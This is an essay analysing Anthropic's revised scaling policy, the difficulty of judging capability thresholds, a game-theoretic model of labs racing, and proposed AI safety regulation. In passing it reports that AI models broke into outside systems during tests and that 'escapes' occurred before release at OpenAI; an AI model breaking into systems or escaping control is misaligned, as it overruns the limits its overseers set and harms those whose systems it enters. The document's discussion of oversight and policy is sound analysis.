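Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with narrower promises.

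| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Its safeguards aren't ready for the next level of ability | It has a clear lead but can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or all relevant rivals can make such a case and its own protection is weaker than theirs |
| Whether rivals' behaviour matters | No | Yes |
| What it promises in any case | To have the safeguards for each level in place | To publish safety goals, report progress and assess its models' risks |

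The new promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The promise to match careful rivals applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of its rivals are careful, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are four rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of qualifying as careful, the chance that all four qualify is only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

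Anthropic's main reason was that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that the higher levels might require security no company could achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

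Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded AI companies' safety promises were worthless. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Anthropic was weakening its commitments because of competition, an account Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company itself cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

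Anthropic's argument about security is the more persuasive one. If a company can't meet a standard without a government's help, promising to meet it before continuing could mean stopping indefinitely. Competition is a weaker reason for changing course, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation came closer.

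To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly and made it before reaching the higher levels. An earlier revision had worse timing. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the kinds of insider its security was required to stop. After the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it also makes loosening a rule seem routine. A company could let stricter rules take effect immediately, but delay looser ones by 90 days and keep models already in training under the old rules.

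Anthropic says that having to comply with the old policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched the filters on in May 2025. A rule can work well when engineers know how to satisfy it and doing so is not too burdensome.

Anthropic has also stopped work that its new rules didn't clearly require it to stop. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, it paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, according to Qianlong. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions suggest that the company was still cautious after it dropped the promise. But the promise was meant for times when managers no longer wanted to be cautious, and these decisions don't show what the company would do then.

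### When tests no longer settle the question

Even a company determined to follow its rules may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue confidently that their risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the models would help someone make a weapon, because laboratory work also takes practical skill. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

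Automated AI research is even harder to test for. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Nobody can test that directly before deciding what safeguards to use. Short research tasks are a substitute, but they stop being informative once models score near the maximum.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. None thought it could. The employees used the model for real work, so they could notice weaknesses that a test would miss, such as losing track of a project after a few days.

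The strength of a unanimous answer depends on whether people reached it separately. Suppose the model could do the job, and each employee had a 30% chance of recognising this. If their judgements were independent, the chance that all 16 would miss it is

0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.3%.

But colleagues use the same tools, hear the same opinions and may share an unusually demanding idea of what a junior researcher does. If all 16 effectively shared one judgement, the chance of missing it would be 70%.

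Employees also have a stake in the answer, because a "yes" could bring restrictions on their own work. METR's trial with programmers found that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster. With the survey, the builders' opinion again decides whether the strict rule applies, which is the problem the threshold was supposed to solve.

A company can still make such a survey more useful. Before anyone sees the model, it could fix the question and the number of "yes" answers that would trigger safeguards. It could ask for probabilities, collect answers before staff discuss them, and give the same question to outside researchers who have used the model for several weeks. For example, it might commit to act if three of 16 people gave at least a 50% chance that the model could do the job, instead of deciding afterwards how seriously to take them.

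### Why each company waits for the other

Suppose two companies could each release a risky model now or wait until it is safer. The table gives the value of each choice to one company, counting both profit and the danger it wants to avoid. The values are the same for the other company.

| | The other waits | The other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Release | 8 | 4 |

If both wait, each gets 10, and neither could do better by releasing its model. If both release, each gets 4, and a company that waited alone would get 0. Either outcome can therefore last, even though both companies prefer that both wait.

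What matters is how much they trust each other. If one company thinks the other will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* and releasing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Waiting is better only if

10*p* > 4*p* + 4, that is, if *p* > 2/3.

The more companies there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will wait. Suppose a company has four independent rivals, and waiting is worthwhile only if all four wait. Even if it is 90% sure of each one, the chance that all four will wait is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, just below the two-thirds it needs, so the race could continue even if every company is fairly trustworthy.

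Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to match its rivals' caution once it has evidence of it, which suits a company in this position. But if every company made the same promise and waited for the others to prove themselves, nobody would go first. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis joined Altman in backing Amodei's September call for a slower pace, which makes it a little more plausible that everyone would wait.

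Safety measures also use resources that a less careful rival can put to other work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) calls this a severe efficiency tax on AI research. If only half of OpenAI's computing power went to work that needed monitoring, its total use would rise by about 10%.

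Some companies might prefer to release even if everyone else waited. If releasing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each company would release whatever the other did, and better information about its rival wouldn't help. A fine of 3 for releasing early would reduce the 12 to 9, so each company would do better to wait if the other waited. The fine would have to exceed 4 to make waiting better whatever the other did. Agreements that let companies check on each other can therefore be enough when each company would wait if it trusted the other to wait, but when companies would release anyway, the agreement needs a penalty.

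### Rules from outside

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, mainly addressed the problem of trust. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to be able to coordinate a slowdown, but did not demand an immediate one. If the tools let each country verify what the others are training, they could raise *p* enough for companies to wait. They would do little if governments never agreed on when to use them.

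In November 2026, Amodei proposed that the law require the leading companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it influenced its successor. If a company needs 180 days to build each generation, a 75-day wait would increase that to 255 days, and the company would complete about three generations in two years instead of four. The delay would be shorter if staff could do other work on the next model during the wait. The rule would also need a clear test of what counts as "much stronger", or the company would again decide for itself when the rule applied.

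Both escapes happened before release, so outside evaluators and a government power to stop training address what went wrong at OpenAI better than a rule about product launches would. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That ability is necessary but would not have been enough in July, when OpenAI took a week to learn about the attack. The European Union went further in August, when it gained powers to inspect models before release, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

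OpenAI also wants binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI endorsed four California bills at the same time, and said it had previously declined to endorse some of them.

When leading companies ask for regulation, they may be seeking an advantage. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that regulated companies influence the rules for their own benefit. A $50 million assessment would take 1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year and half the budget of one that spends $100 million. A compulsory wait could also make it harder for others to catch up with whichever company was ahead when it began.

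Companies have a commercial interest in weak competitors, which is a good reason to examine how lawmakers write the rules. But the companies may also be right that their technology is dangerous, so their motive doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary. Lehane says the requirements should cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, and not startups. If the law set that limit by capability, a small company would avoid the costs until it built a comparable model. The leading companies would face the restrictions first, and if the government could block training, it could block Anthropic's.

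The details would show whom the law favoured. A version designed to resist industry capture would have thresholds set by people without ties to the leading companies, evaluators paid from public funds or a common levy, and the same deadlines for challengers and incumbents. Lawmakers could also test a draft against past cases. If a bill would have let OpenAI keep training through the summer of 2026 without any outside check, the company could easily support it, and it would have changed very little.
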